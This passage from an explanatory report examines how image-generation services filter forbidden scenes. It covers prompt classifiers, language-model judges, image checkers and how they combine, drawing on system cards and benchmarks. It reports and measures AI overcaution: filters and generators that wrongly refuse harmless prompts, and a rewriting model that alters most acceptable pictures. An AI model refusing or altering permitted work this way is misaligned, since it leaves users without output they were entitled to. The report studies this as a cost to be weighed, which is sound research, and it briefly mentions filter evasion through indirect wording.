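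Research on hate speech offers less evidence. *Hate Lingo* (2018) used SEMAFOR to compare two kinds of hateful tweets. Tweets aimed at a particular person more often evoked frames for intentional acts and hindering, while those about whole groups more often evoked frames for religion and killing. The comparison doesn't show that frames can separate hateful tweets from harmless ones.

Later work on *implicit* hate speech, which *Latent Hatred* (2021) defines by its coded or indirect language, is closer to the problem of unnamed scenes. The *Latent Hatred* dataset pairs each hateful message with a plain statement of what it implies. *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (2026) sorts messages by whether a reader needs the surface meaning, the identity of a hidden target, or missing context to judge them, and uses a different detection method for each group. A frame dictionary seems most useful for the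 surface meaning, because the other two depend on knowledge that the words don't supply.

### From health records to prompts

A health record gives a classifier much more evidence than a prompt does. It may describe symptoms, treatment, family circumstances and earlier visits, so several weak clues can support the same conclusion. The sentence about the girl and the candles has fewer than 20 words, and one misread verb could remove the only useful clue.

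Mistakes also have different consequences. Dutra and colleagues accepted some false alarms because missing a victim would be worse, and a health worker can read a flagged record before acting on it. But an image service usually blocks a prompt immediately. With a precision of 0.726, more than a quarter of its blocks would be wrong. That share could be much higher in ordinary use, where presumably few requests are forbidden.

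Finally, the doctors and nurses were trying to record what their patients had told them, whereas some people who write prompts are trying to get past a filter. A pattern built around "hit" or "party" fails when they describe the scene without that word.

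## Do trained classifiers and language-model judges catch unnamed scenes, and at what cost?

Even without a frame dictionary, trained classifiers and language models can catch many prompts that describe a forbidden scene in words that aren't on a blocklist. It is less clear how well they handle prompts that mention only props, because the main tests don't separate those prompts from other indirect ones. Their main drawback is that they also block harmless prompts. Most prompts are presumably harmless, so even a filter that rarely makes mistakes can stop more harmless prompts than harmful ones.

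### Comparing a prompt with forbidden concepts

Latent Guard is a prompt classifier that, like a keyword filter, checks prompts against a list, but it compares meanings instead of spellings. Each item on the list is a concept, such as "murder". Liu, Khakzar and colleagues (2024) built Latent Guard on CLIP's text encoder, which they left unchanged, and trained only a small extra layer.

A prompt's embedding reflects all its words, so in a long prompt the harmless words can outweigh the harmful one. The extra layer reduces this problem with cross-attention, the calculation a diffusion model uses to draw on a prompt. The query comes from the concept, and the keys and values come from the prompt's tokens. For the concept "murder" and the prompt "a man gets murdered", the layer should give most of the weight to "murdered" and little to "man". The layer therefore produces a different embedding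 of the prompt for each concept on the list.

Let *h*(*c*) be the embedding of a concept *c*, and *h*(*p*, *c*) the embedding of the prompt *p* that the layer computes for that concept. If *C* is the list of concepts, the rule is:

block *p* if and only if *D*(*h*(*c*), *h*(*p*, *c*)) < γ for some *c* in *C*

*D* is the cosine distance, which is close to 0 when two vectors point in almost the same direction, and γ is a threshold the company chooses. For the birthday ban, *C* could contain just "birthday party". If the cake sentence were at a distance of 0.3 from that concept and γ were 0.4 (both numbers are invented), the filter would block the sentence even though no word matches.

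To train the layer, the researchers had a language model write prompts for 578 harmful concepts, then rewrite each prompt without the concept. For example, "a man gets murdered" became "a man gets kissed". Training moved each concept's embedding closer to its harmful prompts and further from the harmless rewrites.

Leaving the harmless prompts out of training lowered the classifier's AUC on prompts that used synonyms from 91.4 to 60.7, where guessing would give 50. On prompts that named the concept, AUC fell only from 98.5 to 92.2. Matching a named concept is evidently much easier to learn than recognising the same concept in other words.

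### When the prompt uses a synonym

Liu and colleagues compared five filters on 145 concepts absent from Latent Guard's training data. Half of the test prompts were harmless. The other half named a concept in one version of the test and used a synonym for it in a second version.

Both versions used the same harmless prompts, so any change in accuracy comes from the harmful half. The share of harmful prompts caught therefore changes by twice as much as accuracy, which gives the last column of the table. The two similarity filters use existing encoders without the extra layer.

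| Filter | Accuracy, concept named | Accuracy, synonym used | Change in share of harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword filter | 89.5% | 48.2% | −83 points |
| CLIP similarity | 67.2% | 57.2% | −20 points |
| BERT similarity | 73.9% | 59.4% | −29 points |
| Language model | 74.6% | 75.7% | +2 points |
| Latent Guard | 86.7% | 82.4% | −9 points |

The keyword filter failed almost completely on the synonyms, while Latent Guard did only slightly worse. It also did about as well on these new concepts as on the ones it was trained on, so a company could add a concept to the list without retraining the classifier.

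However, replacing a word with a synonym mostly produces same-frame misses. One test prompt replaces "physical abuse" with "brutalization" and also mentions bruised faces. A prompt that mentioned only the bruises would be closer to an unnamed scene that the reader has to invoke.

The researchers also ran tests on I2P, the collection of real users' prompts that often lead to inappropriate pictures without using abusive language. They mixed these prompts with harmless captions. Latent Guard was 70.1% accurate, even with a threshold chosen to suit this collection. The language model was 65.0% accurate and the keyword filter 48.5%.

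### Asking a language model what the picture would show

A language-model judge uses the service's content policy, rather than a list of concepts, to decide whether the picture a prompt describes would break the rules. The service can also instruct it to describe the picture first. Given the prompt about the girl blowing out candles among children in paper hats, a good judge would describe a child's birthday party, then apply the ban to that description. It would describe the cake and candle on the café table as a café scene and let that prompt pass.

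In Fillmore's terms, the judge would have invoked the frame and put it into words that the policy can refer to.

Liu and colleagues asked WizardLM-7B-Uncensored, a small open language model, whether each prompt was safe. It got about a quarter of the answers wrong, but it did no worse with synonyms than with named concepts, so its mistakes must have had some cause other than the missing word.

Larger models would probably do much better now, although even the best still miss many harmful combinations of harmless pictures.

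Speed is a smaller obstacle than it was. Latent Guard took about a millisecond to check a prompt against 578 concepts, and the language model took 0.38 seconds. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), the company's faster image model takes at least six seconds to make a picture. A judge that takes under half a second would therefore add little to the wait, though one that reasons at length before answering would add more.

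### What prompt checks catch in a deployed service

The best figures for a deployed prompt check come from OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026). OpenAI let the generator run on prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures, then measured how many of the resulting forbidden pictures the prompt check would have prevented.

In the standard mode, the generator made 685 forbidden pictures, and the prompt check caught 77.2% of them. In the "thinking" mode, where the model reasons and can search the web before it draws, the generator made 464 forbidden pictures, and the check caught only 47.8% of them.

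The lower figure may reflect harder prompts rather than a worse check. OpenAI had trained the thinking model to turn harmful requests into safe pictures, and 6.7% of its pictures were forbidden, compared with 22.0% in the standard mode. The prompts that still led to forbidden pictures were probably those whose harm is hardest to recognise from the text. Some of them may have described unnamed scenes, but OpenAI didn't sort the prompts by how they conveyed the harm.

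Between April and September 2026, OpenAI changed its description of the first check from "safety classifiers" to policy checks by a language model. The September card for Images 2.5 gives no separate score for that check, but it breaks down the whole system's results by subject. With the stronger image model, the checks stopped 89.1% of the sexual prompts and let a forbidden picture through for 0.52%. They stopped 10.2% of the prompts about violent and nonviolent wrongdoing and let a forbidden picture through for 2.86%.

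These percentages are consistent with test sets of 193 and 245 prompts. If those sizes are right, the checks failed on one of 173 dangerous sexual prompts and seven of 32 dangerous prompts about wrongdoing. The numbers are small, but the difference makes sense because wrongdoing depends more on people's roles than sexual content does.

Neither card reports how often the check blocks harmless prompts while catching 77.2% of the forbidden pictures.

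### Checking and repairing a rewritten prompt

The text a prompt check sees depends on when the check runs. In the image generator that OpenAI released with GPT-4o in 2025, the check ran after the chat model had passed the request to the image tool, so it could catch a scene that the chat model had named while expanding the request. For the video generator Sora 2, OpenAI also runs safety models on text describing the scene in the output.

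Rewriting can remove the forbidden scene as well as name it, so a service can repair a prompt instead of blocking it. But a rewriter that reads only text may write a prompt that looks harmless and still produces a forbidden picture, because it has no way of knowing what the generator will add. Jeon, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Prompt Refinement for Safer Text-to-Image Generation*, therefore trained a model that also looks at the picture. Their method has three steps:

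1. The generator makes a picture from the user's prompt.
2. The model compares the picture with the original prompt, then either accepts the picture or writes a new prompt.
3. The generator makes a picture from the new prompt, and the second step repeats.

The process ends when the model accepts a picture or reaches a fixed number of rounds, in which case the user receives the last picture without another check. In training, the model earned a reward for each picture:

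*R* = *S* + β*A*

*S* is a safety score from the image checker Q16, *A* measures how well the picture matches the user's original prompt, and β sets how much the match counts.

Jeon and colleagues tested their method on 300 prompts from I2P with Stable Diffusion 1.4. Automatic checks flagged 49% of the pictures as inappropriate when no protection was used. An earlier method that rewrote only the text reduced this to 24%, and theirs reduced it to 18% after one round and 13% after three. Q16 was both one of the automatic checks and the source of the training reward, which may make their method look more effective than it is.

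The pictures also matched users' original prompts less closely, with the matching score falling from 0.233 in the first round to 0.212 in the third. Each extra round also requires generating another picture.

The model rewrote too often. About half of the original pictures were acceptable by the automatic checks, but the model accepted only 8% of them on the first pass. A larger version accepted 37%. The training examples may be part of the reason, because the team wrote them with GPT-4.1 under instructions to show "zero tolerance for questionable content". Changing a user's harmless picture is a mild form of wrongful block that is harder to notice than a refusal.

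### Does a judge infer the scene or learn a longer list?

A classifier or judge could be frame-aware without having any frames built in, as long as it infers the scene a prompt describes. But a model that has only learned thousands of suspicious phrases could also score well on many of the same tests.

Latent Guard seems to work more like a longer keyword list. When Liu and colleagues removed half of its concepts, its accuracy on unsafe prompts collected by other researchers fell from 79.4% to 60.0%. With a tenth of the concepts left, it was 54.8%. Each concept covers many wordings, but scenes whose concept is missing tend to get through.

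This evidence isn't conclusive. Any filter should allow anything it hasn't been set to block, and Liu and colleagues present the dependence on a list as an advantage because a company can change its policy by editing it. A stronger reason for doubt is that Latent Guard relies on CLIP, which is poor at representing who does what to whom.

A language-model judge has no list to shorten, so it needs a different test, and the birthday ban would work well. Training data for content moderation includes many examples of forbidden violence but probably none of forbidden birthday parties, so a model trained on it can't have learned a set of suspicious phrases for them. Given the ban in one sentence, a judge that infers scenes should block the Julia sentence and allow the rack of birthday cards.

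Researchers could then keep the props and change the situation. "A girl in a shop stacks paper hats beside the candles and cakes" has much the same objects as the prompt about the girl at her party, but no party. Adding the sentence about Christmas Eve to the Julia prompt would also keep the props. A judge that infers the scene should change its answer in both cases, while one that counts props should not.

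If the judge gives a probability, removing the props one at a time would also help show how it combines them. If it adds up clues, the probability should fall a little with each removal. If it looks for a single situation that explains all the details, the probability should fall sharply once another situation explains the remaining ones just as well.

The judge's written description is weaker evidence, because the model might base its answer on suspicious words and then write a description to match. Researchers could check this by editing the description, for example by replacing "a birthday party" with "a bakery window". If the judge still blocks the prompt, the description didn't determine its decision.

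### Harmless prompts that look harmful

Harmless and harmful scenes often share props. Surgery and a stabbing both involve a blade, a wound and a person lying down, but the roles differ, with a surgeon treating a patient in one and an attacker injuring a victim in the other. A filter that adds up props will confuse the two, and lowering its threshold to catch more stabbings will also block more prompts for surgery.

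Researchers call the refusal of harmless requests *over-refusal*. To measure it, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *OVERT*, used a language model to write 4,600 prompts that look harmful but aren't, in nine categories. One of them asks for a picture of James Bond's driving record. For a sample of 1,800 they also made harmful counterparts, of which 1,785 remained after checks. They then tested four image generators, including DALL·E 3 both through its programming interface (API) and on the ChatGPT website:

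| Generator | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 2.0% | 3.0% | 1.0 points |
| DALL·E 3, API | 18.5% | 57.2% | 38.7 points |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 48.6% | 19.5 points |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 35.9% | 54.6% | 18.7 points |
| DALL·E 3, website | 51.7% | 76.3% | 24.6 points |

Generators that responded more safely to harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.898 (1 would be a perfect match). Cheng and colleagues call this a fundamental trade-off, but not every pair of generators in the table fits it. The API version of DALL·E 3 refused more harmful prompts than Imagen 3 and fewer harmless ones. They credit DALL·E 3's language-model text filter, which is plausible, although they could only observe the generators from outside.

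The refusal rates for harmless prompts are much higher than they would be in ordinary use, because the researchers wanted borderline prompts and kept those that another model, Chameleon-7B, often refused. A language model also decided which prompts were harmless. People who checked samples agreed with it on more than 92% of the prompts in every category, so a few of the refusals may have been justified.

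What counts as harmless also depends on the policy. For example, *OVERT* treats educational use of copyrighted material as acceptable, but a company might reasonably forbid it.

*OVERT* excludes prompts that look safe but aim at a harmful picture, so its harmful prompts are mostly direct. The benchmark therefore measures how often a strict filter blocks safe prompts, but not whether the strictness helps catch unnamed scenes.

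One result suggests that some filters respond to the wrong features. In the illegal-activities category, FLUX1.1 Pro refused 72.5% of the harmless prompts but only 58.4% of the harmful ones. In one pair, it refused a video-game scene about planning a smuggling route and accepted the real-world version. The website version of DALL·E 3 showed the same pattern, refusing 74% of harmless prompts and 67% of harmful ones. But Cheng and colleagues tested only 100 prompts of each kind on the website, so that gap could easily be due to chance.

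Rewriting the harmless prompts to get them accepted reduced refusals in the illegal activities category from 74% to 3% on the DALL·E 3 website, but only 44% of the rewritten prompts kept their original meaning. With FLUX1.1 Pro, 46% of the rewritten prompts in this category still failed.

### The price of a second check

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) shows the same trade-off within one service. OpenAI scored its image generator first with only the prompt and image checks, then with the chat model also able to refuse requests. The table shows those scores as failure rates.

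| Test prompts | Checks | Forbidden output | Wrongful refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| From human testers | Prompt and picture checks | 4.5% | 5.9% |
| From human testers | Chat model as well | 2.9% | 14.4% |
| Written automatically | Prompt and picture checks | 3.1% | 10.1% |
| Written automatically | Chat model as well | 2.5% | 17.0% |
| Realistic requests | Prompt and picture checks | 7.1% | 0.4% |
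| Realistic requests | Chat model as well | 6.8% | 0.7% |

On the human testers' prompts, letting the chat model refuse cut forbidden output by 1.6 percentage points and raised wrongful refusals by 8.5. On realistic requests, both changes were only 0.3 points. The tests with difficult prompts therefore overstate both how much forbidden output an extra check prevents in ordinary use and how many requests it wrongly refuses.

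Wrongful blocks have continued since then. In *API Issue*, a complaint about gpt-image-2 on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer describes some requests that the API refuses but ChatGPT carries out. One complaint isn't enough to tell how common the problem is.

### How many blocks are right?

A low rate of wrongful blocks can still produce a large number of them. Suppose that 5,000 of 1,000,000 prompts are harmful. A filter catches 90% of the harmful prompts and wrongly blocks 2% of the harmless ones:

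| | Prompts | Blocked | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 5,000 | 4,500 | 500 |
| Harmless | 995,000 | 19,900 | 975,100 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 24,400 | 975,600 |

Only 4,500 of the 24,400 blocks are right, or 18%. In general, if π is the share of prompts that are harmful, *r* the share of those that the filter catches, and *w* the share of harmless prompts that it wrongly blocks, the share of blocks that are right is:

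π*r* / (π*r* + (1 − π)*w*)

Because harmless prompts are far more common, *w* matters more than *r*. Catching every harmful prompt would raise the share of correct blocks only from 18% to 20%. For half of the blocks to be correct, the filter would have to cut its wrongful blocks from 2% to about 0.45% of harmless prompts. OpenAI's rate of wrongful blocks on realistic requests in 2025 was close to that, but this doesn't show that half of its blocks were correct, because the result also depends on what share of requests were harmful.

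Now suppose the 500 harmful prompts still getting through mention only props. The company lowers the filter's threshold and catches half of them, but the share of harmless prompts blocked rises from 2% to 5%. The filter now blocks 250 more harmful prompts and 29,850 more harmless ones, or about 119 additional harmless prompts for each additional harmful one.

Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the company forbids. With the original threshold, the filter wrongly blocks 4.4 prompts for each harmful one it stops, which seems acceptable if the harmful pictures would do serious harm and users can easily rephrase harmless requests. The lower threshold makes sense only if one miss is worse than 119 wrongful blocks, which may be true for pictures that sexualise children but probably isn't for company logos.

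The numbers are much larger for a popular service. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that people were creating 4 billion images a week with its products. If each image came from one prompt, a filter that wrongly blocked 2% of a similar number of harmless prompts would stop roughly 80 million a week.

A second judge can reduce wrongful blocks with little extra computation, because it reads only the prompts the first filter flagged. Suppose a slower language model reviews the 24,400 blocked prompts, confirms 95% of the harmful ones and releases 80% of the harmless ones. That leaves 4,275 correct blocks and 3,980 wrongful ones, so 52% of the remaining blocks are correct. But the second judge never reads the 500 harmful prompts that the first filter passed. To catch unnamed scenes among those, the company would have to run the second judge on every prompt.

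## What can a check of the finished picture add?

An image checker can catch many forbidden scenes that a prompt check lets through, because it examines the generated image itself. The clearest figures come from OpenAI's April 2026 test of Images 2.0. In the standard mode, the prompt check missed 156 of 685 forbidden pictures, and the image checker caught 129 of those. In the thinking mode, the prompt check missed 242 of 464, and the image checker caught 184.

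Tests by outside researchers are less encouraging. Current models can usually identify who is doing what to whom, but often misjudge whether a picture breaks a written rule.

### What the generator has settled

The prompt about the grandmother baking for the village fair doesn't specify a cake, but the finished picture shows whether there is one. It also shows anything the generator added by default because of its training data.

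Sometimes the generated picture doesn't match the prompt. In one of the pictures Bellingcat made with Bing, two characters had swapped the roles the prompt gave them. A rule about what pictures may show applies to the swapped version, which can't be examined by checking the prompt alone.

But a prompt can also settle things that a picture leaves open:

| Prompt, and what the generator draws | What the prompt tells a checker | What the picture tells a checker |
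|---|---|---|
| A boy in a paper hat, drawn with balloons and a cake | Nothing about a party | There seems to be a party |
| A quiet office with no birthday decorations, drawn with balloons | The user wanted no decorations | There are decorations |
| A cake with the number 40 on it for a ruby wedding | The occasion is an anniversary | It could be a fortieth birthday |
| Cotton wool on the roofs of a model village | The white material is cotton wool | It looks like snow |

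### Labelling pictures with frames

Researchers have applied FrameNet to pictures as well as sentences. In *Situation Recognition*, Yatskar, Zettlemoyer and Farhadi (2016) had a program identify the main activity in a picture and what fills each of its roles. In their example, a man is clipping a sheep. The man is the agent, the shears are the tool, the wool is what he removes, the sheep is its source, and a field is the place.

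The program's answer has two parts, a verb *v* and a noun for each role in the verb's frame:

*S* = (*v*, {(*e*, *n*(*e*)) for every role *e* in the frame of *v*})

If nothing in the picture fills a role, *n*(*e*) is ∅, much as FrameNet's annotators record a missing element in a sentence.

The team's dataset, imSitu, has 126,102 pictures covering 504 verbs, with three labelled situations for each picture, according to AI2's *About imSitu*. Yatskar and colleagues found that predicting the whole situation worked better than recognising the activity and the objects separately. That makes sense, because shears are easier to identify once the program has identified clipping a sheep as a likely activity.

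Most situations are rare, though. Only 21,505 of the 205,095 different situations in imSitu occur more than three times. *Commonly Uncommon* (2016) identified this sparsity as a significant problem for the programs of the time. *Grounded Situation Recognition* (2020) extended the task to include locating each participant in the picture.

Accuracy has improved but remains low. In *Dynamic Scene Understanding from Vision-Language Representations*, Pruss, Alper and Averbuch-Elor (2025) trained a language model to write out the frame as text from an existing image encoder's output. It named the right verb for 58.9% of imSitu's test pictures and got every role right for 31.6%. An older system, CoFormer, scored 44.7% and 22.2%. The test is probably stricter than a content policy would be, since more than one of the 504 verbs may suit the same picture.

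Even a perfect label for the picture could leave out the forbidden scene, as frame labels on a sentence can. For the girl at her party, the label might give blowing as the activity and the candles as the target without mentioning a birthday.

### Recognising who does what

General vision-language models, which can answer questions about a picture in ordinary language, don't need a fixed list of verbs. In *ROLECUE*, Abtahi and Maksud (2026) showed 192 generated pictures of two people, one in red and one in blue, to eight recent open models. For each picture, they asked which person was doing the action, such as pushing the other. The models answered correctly for 92% to 100% of the pictures.

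Many of the errors involved chasing. One model picked the right person in only 6% of the chasing pictures, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so it seems to have regularly mistaken the person in front for the chaser. A still picture of two people running gives few clues about who is chasing whom. The questions named the action, so the models only had to identify who played which role.

A checker also has to compare the picture with a sentence, and some of the models were much worse at that. Qwen3-VL-8B identified the right person in 99% of the pictures and correctly interpreted all the Japanese sentences in which the person acting was mentioned first. But it was right only 63% of the time when judging whether such a sentence matched the picture. The larger Qwen3-VL-32B was nearly perfect at the same task, so this weakness may matter mainly to companies that use small models to save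 money.

Kwon, DG and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, tested how much models rely on the action when matching a caption to one of ten pictures. Three models chose correctly 91% to 92% of the time. They still scored above 90% when the researchers replaced the verb with a phrase like "doing something", because the people, objects and setting were enough to identify the picture.

The researchers then replaced each correct picture with another that showed the same kind of action in a different scene. GPT-5.6 Sol fell to 74.3%, Google's Gemma3-12B to 59.3% and CLIP to 43.7%. Without the verb, all three scored about 40%, so GPT-5.6 Sol used the verb well in this version of the test, while CLIP hardly used it. Some of the remaining errors may come from flaws in the test, since in a sample of 200 items the majority of three people agreed with the intended answer about 91% of the time, excluding seven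 items where all three disagreed.

Both studies suggest that the best current models can recognise an action and its participants. But a high score on ordinary pictures doesn't prove that a model can do this, because it can often infer the answer from familiar objects. An image checker that relied on those objects would confuse the café table with a birthday party, as a filter that counts props does.

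### Checkers with fixed categories

Early image checkers looked for a fixed set of forbidden things. The one supplied with Stable Diffusion, for example, looks for 20 sensitive concepts, such as "nude". Another checker, Q16, compares a picture's embedding with two learned embeddings, one for morally acceptable pictures and one for unacceptable ones.

*UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested eight checkers on about 10,000 pictures in 11 categories. Two of the five conventional checkers covered only sexual content. Stable Diffusion's checker had an F1 of 0.83 on sexual pictures from the web but 0.73 on AI-generated ones. The researchers found that checkers trained only on real-world images made errors on painterly styles and grids of small pictures. GPT-4V did best overall, with an F1 of 0.71, but using it to check 1,000 pictures cost about $20 and took 50 minutes. The human labellers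 agreed only moderately about which pictures were unsafe, so no checker could have scored perfectly.

The choice of checker still makes a large difference. Leng and colleagues compared three checkers with human labels on 400 generated pictures. Stable Diffusion's checker agreed with the labels 59.0% of the time, Unsafe Diffusion 73.5%, and the Moderation API 89.2%.

A checker with fixed categories can't enforce a ban on birthday parties unless someone trains it to. Companies can also disagree about whether the same picture is acceptable. For *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) had people label the same pictures under five different policies. The most permissive policy forbade none of them, while the strictest forbade 59%, including a picture of a couple embracing. Guard models trained on a single policy did much worse when the policy changed.

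### Checkers that read a policy

The newer approach gives the picture and the policy to a multimodal model, which accepts both text and pictures. A company could then ban pictures of birthday parties by adding one sentence to the policy.

Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues (2025), in *SafetyPairs*, tested models on 1,510 pairs of nearly identical pictures. For each pair, they took a picture that broke a written policy and used an image editor to change only the offending detail. No model was right more than 76% of the time, and the most common mistake was to accept both pictures. GPT-4o caught 39% of the forbidden pictures, and its precision of 75% implies that it wrongly flagged about 13% of the allowed ones.

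*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests models by changing the policy while keeping the picture the same, whereas *SafetyPairs* changes the picture. Its benchmark has 2,000 cases built from 265 pictures. In each case, the model receives seven rules and must block the picture if it breaks any of them. Almost every picture is allowed in some cases and forbidden in others, so a model can't succeed by learning which pictures look dangerous.

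| Checker | Correct decisions | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.3% | 1.1 seconds |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 60.2% | 0.1 seconds |
| Qwen3.5-35B, reasoning first | 67.2% | 13.1 seconds |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8% | 1.0 seconds |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.2% | 6.0 seconds |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 78.1% | 0.2 seconds |
| People | 89.0% | – |

PolicyShiftGuard-7B, which the team trained for this task, did best overall, but half of the cases used kinds of policy included in its training. On the other half it scored 69.9%, behind Gemini's 78.3%. Ordinary pictures should be easier, because the test cases are deliberately close to the boundary between allowed and forbidden. The table also doesn't include the strongest models of late 2026.

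The way the team produced the correct answers may be more useful than the scores. Three models first recorded facts about each picture, such as whether it contained a real weapon or had a medical setting, and a majority vote settled disagreements. If *A*(*x*) is the list of facts about a picture *x*, and *f* is a policy written as a rule that a computer can apply, the answer is:

block *x* if and only if *f*(*A*(*x*)) is true

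This resembles the filter that parses a prompt into frames, then checks a condition on the roles. For the birthday ban, the facts could include who is blowing out candles and whether others are watching. A company could then see whether a mistake came from the facts or the rule. But it would have to decide beforehand which facts to record, and a scene that depended on an unrecorded fact would get through.

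OpenAI's image checker, which also reasons about written policies, caught 87.3% of the forbidden pictures in the standard mode and 76.9% in the thinking mode. These figures look better than the benchmark scores, but they cover only forbidden pictures, so they don't measure how often the checker wrongly blocks acceptable ones.

### What a picture can't show

A checker can recognise every object in a picture and still miss the harmful scene they form, as Bing's probably did with the cartoon characters in their cockpits. *SingGuard* (2026), a paper on guard models, notes that benchmarks rarely test combinations of harmless parts alongside the other demands on a checker. In *Multimodal Pragmatic Jailbreak on Text-to-image Models*, Liu, Lai and colleagues (2025) tested nine generators and found that all of them could produce pictures containing written text in which the image and the words were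 harmful only in combination. They also found that common filters failed to stop these pictures.

Other facts aren't in the picture. A realistic picture of a mayor eating cake at a party is harmless until someone presents it as a photograph from an evening when the mayor claimed to be ill. The image checker would need information about that evening, what the mayor had said, and how the user meant to present the picture. The prompt or the earlier conversation might contain some of this information, but often the service has none of it.

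Checking the picture also requires generating it first, whereas a prompt check can stop a request before the generator starts. OpenAI's users make 4 billion pictures a week. If OpenAI had to discard 1% of them (an invented share) and each took six seconds to generate, it would waste about 67,000 hours of generation a week.

### When two checks miss the same scenes

Suppose a service blocks a picture if either the prompt check or the image checker objects. Let *m*(P) be the prompt check's miss rate and *m*(I) the image checker's. If their mistakes were unrelated, the share of forbidden pictures that got past both would be:

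*M* = *m*(P) × *m*(I)

In general, the second factor has to be the image checker's miss rate on pictures whose prompts got past the prompt check. If those pictures are unusually hard for the image checker too, *M* will be higher than the simple product. At worst, the better check already catches everything the weaker one does, so adding the weaker one catches nothing more.

The figures from OpenAI make it possible to compare the product with what happened:

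| Mode | Prompt check missed | Image checker missed | Product | Both missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 22.8% | 12.7% | 2.9% | 3.9% |
| Thinking | 52.2% | 23.1% | 12.0% | 12.5% |

In the standard mode, 27 pictures got past both checks, compared with the 20 expected if the checks' mistakes were independent. A difference that large would arise by chance about one time in 20. In the thinking mode, 58 got past both, compared with an expected 56. The two checks therefore had at most a slight tendency to miss the same pictures.

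That result supports using both checks, but the test may understate how often they miss the same picture. An automated grader decided which pictures were forbidden, so any forbidden picture it failed to recognise was left out of the count, even if both checks had missed it too. The grader and both checks seem especially likely to miss forbidden scenes made of harmless objects.

Overlap can also come from mixing easy and hard scenes, even when the checks' mistakes are unrelated within each kind. In an invented example, each check misses 4% of the scenes that a prompt names and 40% of those that it only implies through props, and half of the forbidden pictures are of each kind. Each check then misses 22% overall, and multiplying the two rates gives 4.8%. But the share that both miss is 0.16% for named scenes and 16% for implied ones, which averages 8.1%.

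Real test sets mix easy and hard subjects, such as sexual content and wrongdoing in OpenAI's September 2026 test. To learn how well its two checks work together on unnamed scenes, a company would have to test them on those scenes alone.

Both checks would also miss a scene that depends on an event neither model had been trained on, because neither the prompt nor the picture would supply the missing information. Using models from different developers might help, though their training material may be much the same.

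For wrongful blocks, overlap is an advantage. If the prompt check would wrongly block a share *w*(P) of harmless requests, the image checker a share *w*(I), and both of them a share *w*(both), the service wrongly blocks:

*W* = *w*(P) + *w*(I) − *w*(both)

If the prompt check has an error rate of 2% and the image checker 1%, the total is 3% if they never make the same mistake, and 2% if the image checker wrongly blocks only pictures whose prompts the other check would also have blocked. Both might well block a surgery scene. A good prompt check would pass the ruby wedding cake, but the image checker might then block it after mistaking it for a fortieth birthday cake.
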